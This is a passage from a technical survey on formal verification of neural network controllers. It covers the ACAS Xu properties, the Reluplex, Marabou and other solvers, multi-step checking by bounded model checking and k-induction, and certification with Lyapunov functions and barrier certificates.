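None of these results shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, and the formulas contain no equations for how the two aircraft move. For example, a set of networks that alternated between advising strong left and strong right turns would satisfy property 3 at every step while the aircraft flew almost straight towards the intruder. Property 1 is even weaker because it limits the score for clear of conflict without requiring it to be the lowest, so the network could advise an unnecessary turn and still satisfy the property.

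A proof about a flight would also have to follow the switches between networks, because each advisory helps select the network that gives the next one. It would need assumptions about how quickly the aircraft turns and what the intruder does. Other researchers had already identified regions in which a related system, which stores its advice in a lookup table, is safe from collisions. Katz and colleagues suggest combining that work with Reluplex to prove that the networks' advice prevents collisions.

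The one-decision results are still useful because earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a wrong advisory for an input between those tested.

### Planet and the first Marabou

Rüdiger Ehlers presented another specialised solver, Planet, in 2017. It also combines a SAT engine with linear arithmetic, but it gives the arithmetic solver useful information about a ReLU before the engine chooses a side. If z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU runs along zero and then rises to 1. Three linear constraints enclose it in a triangle:

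h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (z + 1)/2.

In the query about whether the absolute-value network can reach 1.5, these constraints give h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Their sum y is therefore at most 1, so the query is unsat without any split. Bounding each neuron by 1 would only have shown that y is at most 2. The triangle includes values that the real ReLU cannot produce, so the solver still has to split when the enclosure is too loose. When a partial choice of active and inactive neurons has no solution, Planet learns a clause from the conflict.

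Marabou followed in 2019, developed by a group that included several of the Reluplex researchers. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) says it began as a from-scratch implementation of the Reluplex procedure. Reluplex had used a modified version of an existing linear programming package, but Marabou had its own simplex engine. It handled ReLUs and the maximum of several values, but at first it could do little reasoning about the network as a whole.

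### Marabou 2.0

Marabou 2.0 uses DeepSoI by default instead of the Reluplex repairs. DeepSoI adds up how far each ReLU is from being consistent and tries to reduce the total to zero. For a single ReLU with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, a suitable measure is the smaller of h and h − z, which is zero exactly when h = max(0, z). Reluplex repairs one pair at a time and may break another, while DeepSoI accounts for the effect on all pairs. The search is partly random, but Wu and colleagues state that it provably converges to a solution if one exists and consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure in practice. The search also helps Marabou choose the next split, which it makes on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

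Splits also take less computation now. Marabou adds a variable a = h − z for each ReLU, with a ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0. The solver makes the neuron active by adding a ≤ 0, or inactive by adding h ≤ 0. A split therefore changes one bound and no equations, so the solver does not have to recompute the tableau or save a copy for backtracking. In the developers' measurements, this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

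Marabou's other major addition is a component that uses the network's layer structure, whereas Reluplex reasoned mainly about individual ReLUs. Each time the search reaches a new state, the component passes bounds through the network layer by layer and returns any improvements to the solver. By default, it tracks how each neuron depends linearly on earlier ones, which usually gives tighter bounds than treating every neuron as a separate interval. Marabou can infer the layers from the constraints alone, so the component also helps with queries written by hand.

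Marabou can divide a query among several processors. It normally divides the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and the cases of individual neurons otherwise. Alternatively, several processors can attempt the same query with different random choices. If the commercial optimiser Gurobi is installed, Marabou can also pass it the whole query as an integer program.

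Marabou 2.0 supports more than ten types of nonlinear constraint. For sigmoid and tanh, it can start with a linear approximation and refine it wherever a proposed solution is false. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, the Marabou team writes that the solver also handles convolutional networks, networks with connections that skip layers, and graph neural networks. The report lists ACAS Xu among the problem sets Marabou attempted.

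Engineers can load a network into Marabou in ONNX, a common exchange format, and state the property in Python or in VNN-LIB, a specification language for network verification. A query may contain several networks and arbitrary linear constraints, so it can also include a linear model of the plant. Researchers have applied Marabou to policies for robot navigation and for scheduling computing jobs. Marabou can also produce proof certificates for unsat verdicts, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made about ten times smaller.

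### Learning from conflicts

In 2024, Marabou still lacked the full clause learning that general SMT solvers have. *PICID* (2025) adds it by analysing Marabou's proofs. For example, the solver may fix neurons 3, 7 and 12 as active and reach a contradiction. If the proof depends only on neurons 3 and 12, Marabou learns that these two cannot both be active, whatever the state of neuron 7. A general solver finds fewer such short clauses, because many of its conflicts involve every neuron. Tighter bounds make shorter explanations possible, and PICID looks for them.

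Two studies from July 2026 use trial splits in Marabou. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) modifies the solver so that, near the start of the search, it tries splitting on ten candidate neurons before choosing one. A poor choice at that stage slows all of the search below it. Deeper in the search, Marabou returns to its quicker rules of thumb. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses trial splits to derive additional facts for the solver, and tests the idea on ACAS Xu among other problems. Its version of Marabou includes PICID.

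NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses clause learning, as Marabou does. It has the same DPLL(T) framework as Z3, but its theory solver computes bounds on the network's neurons. Of the current specialized solvers, it is perhaps the most similar to a general SMT solver.

### ACAS Xu today

Current tools solve most ACAS Xu queries in seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 queries, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Each query had a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. NeuralSAT solved 183 and took 11 to 43 seconds per proof.

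Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It proved property 1 on all 45 networks in a total of about three minutes, not counting start-up time. Reluplex had needed four and a half days for 41 of them. Property 6 took Vibecheck 8.4 seconds and Reluplex 50 hours. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false, and Vibecheck found a counterexample in 1.5 seconds. The competition also covered properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks, whereas Katz and colleagues had tested them on only 42. Each of these two properties fails on three networks.

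Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement. Vibecheck ran on a machine with a graphics processor and 32 virtual processor cores, but nnenum, which used 64 virtual cores and no graphics processor, proved property 1 on each network in at most 78 seconds. The leading tools also rely much more on bound propagation than Reluplex did, and many of them check large numbers of cases in parallel.

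Marabou did not enter in 2026, so these times are little evidence of its speed. The ACAS Xu networks are becoming too easy to distinguish the best tools from one another. One of the newer problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe is therefore built from existing queries, including some from ACAS Xu, with modified networks. The modified networks compute the same function as the originals but have more neurons whose state the bounds cannot settle.

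## Checking a controller over many time steps

A proof about one advisory does not show which states a sequence of advisories can lead to. To check a sequence, an engineer can copy the closed loop into the query once for every time step. The engineer can instead find a set of states that the loop can never leave, which takes only one copy and gives a guarantee with no time limit.

### Copying the loop

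Bounded model checking asks whether a violation can occur within a fixed number of steps, k. Let I(x) mean that x is an allowed start, T(x, x') that the loop can go from x to x' in one step, and B(x) that x is unsafe. The query is

I(x₀) and T(x₀, x₁) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₀) or … or B(xₖ)).

Each T contains its own copy of the controller and the plant. Akinwande and colleagues also verify loops over a fixed number of steps, and they let the unsafe set change from step to step, which suits a moving obstacle.

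For the two-neuron loop, suppose that runs start between 0 and 2.1 and that states above 3 are unsafe. With five steps the query is unsat, because even the run from 2.1 has only reached 2.759. With six steps it is sat, and the solver could return the start 2.1, which leads to 3.139. A correct five-step proof therefore doesn't show that the controller is safe. A larger k can still miss a later violation. If runs start between 0 and 2.001, for example, the first violation comes at step 18.

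Each copy of the network also adds its own ReLUs, so a query over k steps of a network with n ReLUs has kn ReLUs and up to 2^(kn) activation patterns. Six steps of the two-neuron loop have 12 ReLUs and 4,096 possible patterns. Only seven of these can occur, because the state is never negative and, once below 1, stays there, but a solver still has to rule out the others.

If the loop must eventually reach a goal, with no deadline, a violation is an endless run that never gets there. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) looks for such runs with a finite query. The solver searches for k states that all miss the goal, where the last state equals an earlier one, so the loop can repeat that cycle forever. If the two-neuron loop must eventually reach 0.5 or less, starting at 2 violates this, and one step is enough to find the violation because the state stays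 at 2. Starting at 2.1 is also a violation, but the query misses it because the state grows forever without repeating.

### Sets the loop cannot leave

An inductive invariant is a set S of states that meets three conditions. It contains every allowed starting state, it contains no unsafe state, and one step from any state in S leads to a state in S. A run that starts in S therefore never leaves it. The solver checks each condition by searching for a counterexample, and only the third condition involves the control loop.

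Suppose the two-neuron loop starts between 0 and 1.9, with states above 3 still unsafe. The earlier query about leaving the range from 0 to 2 in one step was unsat, so this range is inductive. It also contains every starting state and no unsafe state, so the loop is safe for all time. The same proof fails with the more obvious candidate, the whole safe range from 0 to 3, because the state 3 leads to 3.5. The loop is still safe, since no run from an allowed start reaches 3.

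Finding a suitable invariant set is hard, and Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) point out in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can do it in every case. *Vancomycert* describes work on barrier certificates, which use a smooth function to mark the boundary of such a set.

### Assuming several safe steps

With k-induction, an engineer can sometimes prove a property for all time without finding a smaller inductive set inside the safe set. The method uses two queries. The first, a bounded model check, looks for an unsafe state among the first k states of any run. The second looks for k safe states in a row followed by an unsafe one, starting from any state, whether or not a run can reach it. If both are unsat, no run can violate the property, because the first query rules out a violation in the first k states and the second rules out a first violation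 after that. For k = 1, this checks that the safe set is inductive.

Suppose a sensor reports the state of the two-neuron loop one step late, so that the reading m satisfies m' = x, and the requirement is that m never exceed 2. The loop again starts between 0 and 1.9, and the initial reading is correct. The proof fails with k = 1 because m = 0 and x = 2.5 satisfy the requirement now but give m = 2.5 one step later. It succeeds with k = 2. If two consecutive readings are at most 2, then x was at most 2 one step before the second reading, because that reading equals the earlier x. Then x is still at most 2, and so is the next reading.

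However, k-induction fails for every k when the requirement is that x stay at or below 3. A run from 2.018 has ten safe states before it exceeds 3, and runs that start closer to 2 stay safe for longer. None of these states is reachable from a start below 1.9, but k-induction does not exclude them, so the proof still needs the range from 0 to 2.

Amir and colleagues apply the same idea to goals. If no run can have k consecutive states outside the goal, every run must reach it within k states. For example, a run of the two-neuron loop that stays between 0 and 1.9 can have six consecutive states above 1, but not seven. An unsat answer for seven states proves that every such run falls to 1 or below within seven states.

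| Method | What unsat proves | What sat means |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking, k steps | no violation in the first k steps | the model has a violation |
| Inductive invariant S | safety for all time, if all three checks are unsat | S does not work; the property remains open |
| k-induction | safety for all time, if both queries are unsat | a violation, if the run begins at an allowed start; otherwise the property remains open |

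### Balancing a pole

Scheibler and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a sigmoid network that controls a cart-pole. The pole starts almost upright, and the network has to move the cart to a certain part of the rail without letting the pole fall. The solver, iSAT3, does not support differential equations, so they approximated the plant's motion numerically in the query, which adds error.

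The experiment compared the plain encoding with one that uses built-in functions to bound the whole network and the whole plant. The simple property concerns which states the loop can reach from a given range of starting states. The harder one concerns whether the loop can reach a particular set of states. Each query was limited to 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory. The table gives the solving times in seconds.

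| Steps | Simple property, plain | Simple property, built-in | Harder property, plain | Harder property, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.34 | 6.1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 95 | 0.36 | 78 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 660 | 0.40 | timeout | 0.98 |
| 10 | out of memory | 0.70 | timeout | 1.7 |
| 500 | out of memory | 75 | – | – |

Part of the gain comes from the order of the calculations. If h₁ = x + h₂ and h₂ = x², a solver that updates h₁ first has to update it again after updating h₂. The plain encoding contains hundreds of constraints like these.

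The 500-step result covers ten seconds of balancing, at 20 milliseconds per control step, but it applies only to the simple property. For that property, the solver mostly carries intervals forward from the start, much like a simulation. For the harder property, it also has to work backwards from the network's output to its input, and the study reports results for at most ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. Intervals also widen with every operation, so the 500-step query needed numbers with 1,024 bits of precision. Scheibler and colleagues conclude that only rather short runs and very basic safety properties can be verified.

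### Internet traffic, video and computing jobs

Controllers in computer networks are easier to verify in some respects. They often have few neurons, and engineers choose their inputs by hand, so each input has a clear meaning. Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, a tool that joins k copies of a policy, one for each decision, into one large network and passes it to Marabou. Many of these policies receive a sliding window of recent measurements. At each step the oldest measurement drops out and a new one enters, so two successive inputs share most of their values, which reduces the search.

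The three policies tested were Aurora, which adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the internet; Pensieve, which picks the resolution for each four-second piece of a video; and DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. Aurora originally had tanh neurons, which Marabou did not support at the time, so the network was retrained with ReLUs instead.

| Policy | Neurons | Requirement | Result |
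|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 48 | with low delay and no loss, do not keep the same rate forever | no violation for k up to 10 |
| Aurora | 48 | with low delay and no loss, eventually raise the rate | violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | 48 | with heavy loss, lower the rate at once | violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | 48 | with persistent heavy loss, eventually lower the rate | no violation for k up to 8; timeouts at 9 and 10 |
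| Pensieve | 384 | with fast downloads, eventually leave the lowest resolution | violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | 384 | with slow downloads, eventually choose the lowest resolution | no violation for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | 20 | with all resources in use, wait before starting a job | violated at k = 1 |

Solving time rose steeply with the number of decisions checked, even though Aurora has only 48 neurons. The queries about persistent heavy loss took seconds for up to three decisions, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven and eight. With nine decisions, they exceeded the 24-hour limit.

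More training might not have fixed the failures. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes. The requirements it met at the end already held after the first episode, and the others never held. The researchers suspect that the reward caused the failures. Pensieve's reward heavily penalises interruptions in playback, which may be why Pensieve learned to be cautious on slow connections but not to take advantage of fast ones.

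The failures were found in modified versions of the three policies, and some of the real systems have rules that override the network. A counterexample may also be unrealistic, because whiRL allows more responses from the environment than can really occur when those responses are too complex to describe exactly.

In whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues added k-induction, which alternates between searching for a violation and attempting a proof, and increases k when neither succeeds. With k = 5, whiRL 2.0 proved in about four and a half hours that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under persistent heavy loss. The proof covers runs of any length, whereas the earlier search took hours to cover eight decisions.

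Amir and colleagues also report a proof, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate when conditions stay excellent. This contradicts the violation that whiRL had found, because a cycle that never raises the rate contains two consecutive decisions not to raise it, which the proof rules out. Both results could be correct only if the networks or the encodings differed. Amir and colleagues say the first version could not verify this property, but they do not explain the discrepancy, so the property should count as unsettled.

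For Pensieve, whiRL 2.0 proved in about 20 minutes that the highest resolution never gets the top score when downloads are slow. The guarantee is narrow because it covers only cases where all eight recorded downloads took the same time, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. For DeepRM, a proof that ignored machine load explained the earlier failures. It showed that whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, the policy ranks starting the second job above waiting, so the counterexamples were typical of its behaviour in such cases.

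### Robot navigation

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used verification to choose between policies that looked equally good. They trained policies for a small wheeled robot with three reinforcement learning algorithms, and selected 780 that had succeeded in at least 96 percent of training runs. Each policy has two layers of 16 ReLUs. Its nine inputs are seven distance readings, the direction to the target and the distance to the target, and its three actions are moving forward, turning left and turning right.

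The robot has no map, so the query needs another way to connect successive distance readings. The researchers set the angle between neighbouring sensors to 30 degrees, the same as one turn of the robot. After a turn, six of the seven readings therefore shift by one position, and only one is new.

Three of the properties concern collisions, and each covers a single decision in which the robot drives into an obstacle although it could have turned away. Three more concern endless turning on the spot. If the robot turns right and then left, or turns 12 times in the same direction, it returns to its original position with the same readings. Because the policy is deterministic, it will then repeat the same moves forever, so a query covering only those turns can find an endless loop. Each query had a 12-hour time limit.

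| Failure | Decisions | ReLUs in the query | Policies with the failure | Policies proved free of it | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 1 | 32 | 699 | 81 | 0 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 1 | 32 | 710 | 70 | 0 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 1 | 32 | 717 | 63 | 0 |
| Alternating left and right turns | 2 | 64 | 619 | 160 | 1 |
| Full circle to the left | 12 | 384 | 87 | 460 | 233 |
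| Full circle to the right | 12 | 384 | 206 | 356 | 218 |

The collision queries usually took seconds, the alternating-turn queries minutes, and the full-circle queries a few hours. Only full-circle queries timed out, and the timeouts made up about 29 percent of that group and 9.6 percent of all queries.

Of the 780 policies, 778 had at least one of the failures. These failures are compatible with the policies' success rates of 96 percent or more, because the queries allow any combination of readings, including some the robot may rarely meet. But Amir and colleagues reproduced flawed behaviour on a physical robot. A faster search that followed the network's gradients found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations.

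The queries covered only turning on the spot, so they do not prove that the two remaining policies reach the target. Either policy could still get stuck in a loop that includes forward moves, for example by circling an obstacle. One policy is also more cautious and needs an obstacle ahead to be twice as far away as the other does before it will move forward.

Verification can also guide training. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, alternate training with verification until every required property holds. Their verifier, Reinfier, can use Marabou and supports properties over several steps. It also searches for the point at which a proof starts to fail, which shows progress that a yes-or-no result would miss. If the output should be above 0, for example, Reinfier might find that the current policy only guarantees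 an output above −5, and after more training above −2. The paper reports tests on six standard control tasks.

### Unlimited time from a query about the network

In these studies, simple linear constraints connect one decision to the next, but many physical plants need differential equations. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes this problem for a drone that can stay in the air indefinitely. Marabou does not support differential equations, and CORA, which computes the states a plant can reach, does not support unlimited time. The paper therefore replaces the intended property with two weaker ones, one that leaves out the drone's overall motion and one with a time limit.

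VerSAILLE, from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, separates the plant from the network. It has three steps:

1. An engineer writes a control envelope, a rule that permits certain actions in each state, such as any acceleration that still leaves a car room to brake. With KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine differential equations with discrete decisions, the engineer proves that every controller that follows the rule is safe for all time. The proof uses an inductive invariant S.
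2. A procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula M(x, u), which guarantees that the envelope permits the action u in state x.
3. A solver looks for a state in S where the network's action does not satisfy M:

x ∈ S and u = π(x) and not M(x, u).

If the query is unsat, the network acts within the envelope whenever the state is in S, and the envelope proof shows that the state stays in S. Teuber and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee then also holds for the network. The query contains one copy of the network and no differential equation, because the proof in KeYmaera X already covers the plant's motion.

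Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a very simple car. It is at a position p > 0, chooses a velocity v, and keeps it for at most T seconds until the controller acts again. The position must stay positive. The envelope permits v if p + Tv > 0, since the car then stays at positive positions until the next decision. The invariant is p > 0, so the query is

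p > 0 and v = π(p) and p + Tv ≤ 0.

Let T be 0.5. A network that computes v = −p passes because p + Tv is 0.5p, which is positive. A network that computes v = −3p fails, for example at p = 1, where the car could reach −0.5 before the next decision.

An envelope may be stricter than necessary, so a network that violates it could still be safe. The guarantee covers a run of any length, but only while the state stays within the range of values the engineer specifies, usually the range on which the network was trained.

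For realistic plants, S and M usually contain products of variables, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which replaces these polynomials with linear bounds and passes the resulting queries to a network verifier. When the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic finds the region around it where every ReLU keeps the same state. The network is linear there, so an SMT solver can check the original polynomials with only the network's inputs as variables.

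They applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with 270 ReLUs in six layers. They took the envelope from an existing proof about collision avoidance, so the result, unlike the ACAS Xu proofs, concerns actual collisions. A collision is defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result assumes that the intruder flies level, and it leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict".

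As in ACAS Xu, the previous advisory determines which network is in use. The tool proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, in 21 and 17 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the network issued an advisory to descend right after one to climb, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. For each unsafe network, the tool took about four to five and a half hours to list all regions with counterexamples, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428. When the intruder could also climb or descend, the two safe networks had counterexamples too.

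The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because the linear bounds alone produced false alarms. In another experiment, a network that steered an airship performed very well on average, but the method showed that unlikely gusts of wind made it unsafe in large parts of its range.

Prebet and colleagues later applied VerSAILLE to a car on a single-lane highway with another car, ahead or behind, whose speed can change. Their envelope prevents collisions for all time, even if the car's reaction time and braking force vary within limits. They checked two networks trained in the simulator supplied with the problem and found numerous counterexamples. They attribute many of these to the simulator, which did not match the written specification.

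An envelope is still useful when a network fails the check. While the car drives, its software can test each action against M and replace any that M forbids. If the network ranks several actions, the software can choose the highest-ranked one that M permits.

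## Checking Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The range from 0 to 2, which proved the two-neuron loop safe for all time, was easy to guess, but a suitable set is rarely so easy to find with several state variables and a hundred neurons. Certificate methods search for a function instead, and a program can adjust the function's parameters until it works. An SMT solver can then check the function by examining a single step of the loop. Lyapunov functions prove convergence to a fixed point, and barrier certificates prove that the loop never enters an unsafe set.

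### Inequalities instead of runs

Suppose the fixed point is 0, and x' is again the state one step after x. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around 0 if

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(x') < V(x) for every other x in the region.

For the two-neuron loop, V = x² meets these conditions for every x below 2. Up to x = 1 the next state is 0.5x, so V falls by 0.75x². Above 1 it falls by

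x² − (1.5x − 1)² = −1.25x² + 3x − 1,

which stays positive until it reaches zero at x = 2.

Between 0.1 and 1.9, V falls by at least 0.0075 per step, which is the decrease at x = 0.1. V starts at 1.9² = 3.61 or less, so 480 such steps would bring it down to 0.01, its value at x = 0.1. Every run from this range therefore gets down to 0.1 within 480 steps. A smaller target takes more steps, but always a finite number, so the state converges to 0. The bound is crude, since the real loop needs at most ten steps, but proving it doesn't require simulating any runs.

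This matters even more when differential equations describe the plant, because their solutions rarely have a formula. If dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), the last condition becomes

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0,

where ∇V(x) lists the slopes of V in the direction of each state variable. The left side is the rate at which V changes during the motion, and it contains the plant's equations but not their solution. For dx/dt = −x − x³ and V = x², for example, the rate is 2x(−x − x³) = −2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative except at 0.

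If V falls throughout a region, the guarantee of attraction covers only a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside that region. For V = x₁² + x₂² on a square centred at the origin, the largest such set is the largest disc that fits in the square. A run that starts near a corner can leave through a side while V is still falling, and nobody has checked the inequality outside the square.

A barrier certificate B separates the allowed starting states from the unsafe ones. In the form that Cao and colleagues use, it satisfies three conditions:

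- B(x) ≥ 0 for every allowed start;
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x') ≥ 0.

These are the conditions for the set of states with B ≥ 0 to be an inductive invariant. For the two-neuron loop, B = 2 − x describes the earlier range from 0 to 2. The third condition is easier to check in continuous time. A run cannot go from positive to negative values of B without passing through zero, so it is enough that B is rising wherever B = 0. In the earlier cosine example, the circle was the boundary B = 0 for the certificate B = 1 − x₁² − x₂².

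Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, recall a standard theorem that a discrete-time system is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate. If a loop is safe, the function B that equals 1 on every state the loop can reach and −1 everywhere else is a certificate, but writing it down requires knowing the reachable states. The theorem therefore does not help find a usable certificate, nor does it guarantee that a particular family of functions contains one. In 2026, Jun Liu and Maxwell Fitzsimmons published a plant with two state variables and polynomial equations that converges to 0 from every start but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Neural networks are a broader family than polynomials, which is one reason to use them as certificates as well as controllers.

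### Proposing, checking and trying again

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a certificate and a solver looks for a state that violates it. Each violation becomes training data for the next proposal.

Suppose the two-neuron loop starts with x between 0 and 1.9, states with x above 3 are unsafe, and the learner searches for a barrier certificate of the form B = c − x. It begins with c = 3, and after each failure it tries the midpoint between 1.9 and the failed value of c.

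| Round | Proposed c | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | sat: state 3 leads to 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.45 | sat: state 2.45 leads to 2.675 |
| 3 | 2.175 | sat: state 2.175 leads to 2.2625 |
| 4 | 2.0375 | sat: state 2.0375 leads to 2.0563 |
| 5 | 1.9688 | unsat |

The final unsat result proves the certificate regardless of how the learner found it, so the learner can be a heuristic with no guarantees. However, the loop may never end. A learner that tried midpoints between 2 and the last failed value would propose 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on forever, and every proposal would fail.

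Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, both as neural networks. They first estimate the plant's equations from measurements, then proceed as follows:

1. Subtract from each network its own output at 0, so that V(0) = 0 and π(0) = 0 hold exactly.
2. Train V to resemble a multiple of the squared distance from 0, as a reasonable starting shape.
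3. Train both networks on sampled states. The loss penalises a state x if V(x) is below ε|x|², or if V falls at a rate slower than ε|x|², where ε is a small margin.
4. Search for violations with fast methods, such as following the gradient of the loss uphill. Add any violations to the training data and repeat step 3 until the search finds none.
5. Give the inequalities to dReal. If it returns delta-sat, sample states around the small box it reports, add those that violate the conditions to the data, and return to step 4.
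6. If dReal returns unsat, analyse the immediate neighbourhood of 0 separately. If that fails, train again.

Step 4 removes candidates that a quick search can refute before the solver has to check them. Step 5 is less reliable, because a delta-sat answer may be a false alarm. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) points out that these spurious counterexamples can add rounds of training. The margin ε helps because a certificate that satisfies the inequalities with room to spare is more likely to pass the solver's loosened check too.

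### The hole around the target

No margin of this kind can survive at the fixed point itself, where V does not fall at all. The query for V = x² on the two-neuron loop shows the difficulty:

0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1.9 and V(x') ≥ V(x).

The query is unsat, because V falls by at least 0.0075 everywhere in this range. With δ = 0.01, dReal may still return delta-sat, because any state where V falls by no more than 0.01, such as x = 0.1, satisfies the loosened query. With δ = 0.001, no state satisfies it, so dReal must return unsat.

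If the range starts at a smaller value r, the fall at that end is only 0.75r², and δ must be smaller than that. For r = 0.01, the limit is about 0.000075. If the range starts at 0, no δ is small enough, because x = 0 always satisfies the loosened query. Users of dReal therefore exclude a small ball around the target from the query. The range likewise stops short of 2 because 2 is also a fixed point.

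The remaining proof shows that runs reach the ball but doesn't cover what they do inside it. Suppose the motor in the two-neuron loop does not respond when the state is below 0.05. The state then grows by half at each step until it passes 0.05, and then the controller halves it. A run from 0.04 goes through 0.06, 0.03, 0.045, 0.068 and 0.034, and never settles. The query from 0.1 to 1.9 is still unsat because the loop is unchanged in that range.

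While collecting test problems, Cao and colleagues found a policy that Ruikun Zhou and colleagues had verified with dReal in 2022 for a plant with two state variables. The verification left out all states within 0.1 of the target. The target is not a fixed point under that policy, so the loop cannot come to rest there.

An exact solver does not need to leave a hole around the origin. With V = x², the query for the two-neuron loop is in polynomial arithmetic, so Z3 can check the whole range 0 < x < 2. For a ReLU network, it may also be possible to check the neighbourhood of the origin by hand, because the controller is exactly linear in any region without a crease, as in the two-neuron loop between 0 and 1.

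Smooth networks need an approximation. Hu and colleagues split the loop near 0 into a linear part and a remainder that shrinks with the square of the distance. In one dimension, suppose

dx/dt = −2x + g(x), where |g(x)| ≤ 5x².

Then V = x² changes at a rate of at most −4x² + 10|x|³, which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 0.4. If dReal's proof covers everything beyond |x| = 0.1, the two proofs overlap and together establish convergence. With several state variables, the level sets of the local quadratic function are ellipses. The hole must fit inside an ellipse that lies entirely within the region where this function decreases, so the largest permissible hole is smaller.

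Li and colleagues, who check certificates by bound propagation, instead relax the inequality slightly. In their example code, the condition amounts to V(x') < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. Over many steps, this guarantees that V falls to about 0.00001, but not to zero, so it proves that runs end up very close to the target but not that they converge to it.

### Networks as certificates

According to Hu and colleagues, the method of training a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together against a solver goes back to *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), by Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao, who used dReal as the solver. They assumed that the plant's equations were known. Zhou and colleagues extended the method to unknown plants by including a bound on the model's error in the inequalities. Their pendulum example has two state variables, and its controller is a single neuron:

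u = 20 tanh(−23.29θ − 5.27ω),

where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The certified region has a radius of 4, with a hole of radius 0.4.

Fossil, a tool that Alessandro Abate and colleagues released in 2021, trains networks as Lyapunov functions or barrier certificates and uses Z3 or dReal to check them. Most of the Fossil problems that Cao and colleagues reproduce have two or three state variables, and the largest has eight but is linear. In three problems that Fossil gave to Z3, the region excludes only the fixed point, whereas the regions for dReal Lyapunov proofs have a hole around it with a radius of 0.01 or 0.1.

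Fossil 2.0, from 2024, can also synthesise controllers and handle discrete-time plants. One example problem is to stabilise the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, using three control inputs. The region is a ball of radius 2 with a hole of radius 0.01.

Hu and colleagues stabilise the same system with one input instead of three. They also report results for an inverted pendulum and an iron ball that an electromagnet holds in the air. Each network has one hidden layer of tanh neurons. The radii in the table are for states rescaled so that every variable runs from −1 to 1.

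| Plant | State variables | Hidden neurons in each network | δ | Radius of the hole | Largest hole the local analysis allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 80 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Magnetic levitation | 3 | 80 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 50 | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

dReal answered unsat in all three cases. For the levitating ball, this was more than the training margin could ensure. At the edge of the hole, training asked V to fall at a rate of only 0.000016, less than δ, so dReal could have returned delta-sat for a perfectly good certificate. Hu and colleagues do not report how long the solver took.

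The local analysis is the weak point. It needs an upper bound on the curvature of the closed-loop equations inside the hole, but Hu and colleagues only estimate this bound by taking the largest value they find at densely sampled points. For the Lorenz system, the argument would fail only if the true maximum were more than eight times the estimate. For the levitating ball, it would fail at about 1.5 times the estimate. Such an error seems unlikely in so small a region, but interval arithmetic could give a guaranteed bound.

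The certified regions are also small. The Lorenz result covers at most the cube where all three variables lie between −1 and 1, while the two other fixed points of the uncontrolled system are at about (±8.5, ±8.5, 27). The magnet result covers air gaps within 1.5 millimetres of the intended 7 millimetres. The pendulum result is stronger in another respect because it allows for measurement errors. Its inequality holds for every plant model compatible with the data and an assumed bound on the noise, so the proof does not require identifying the equations exactly.

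### One function for safety and arrival

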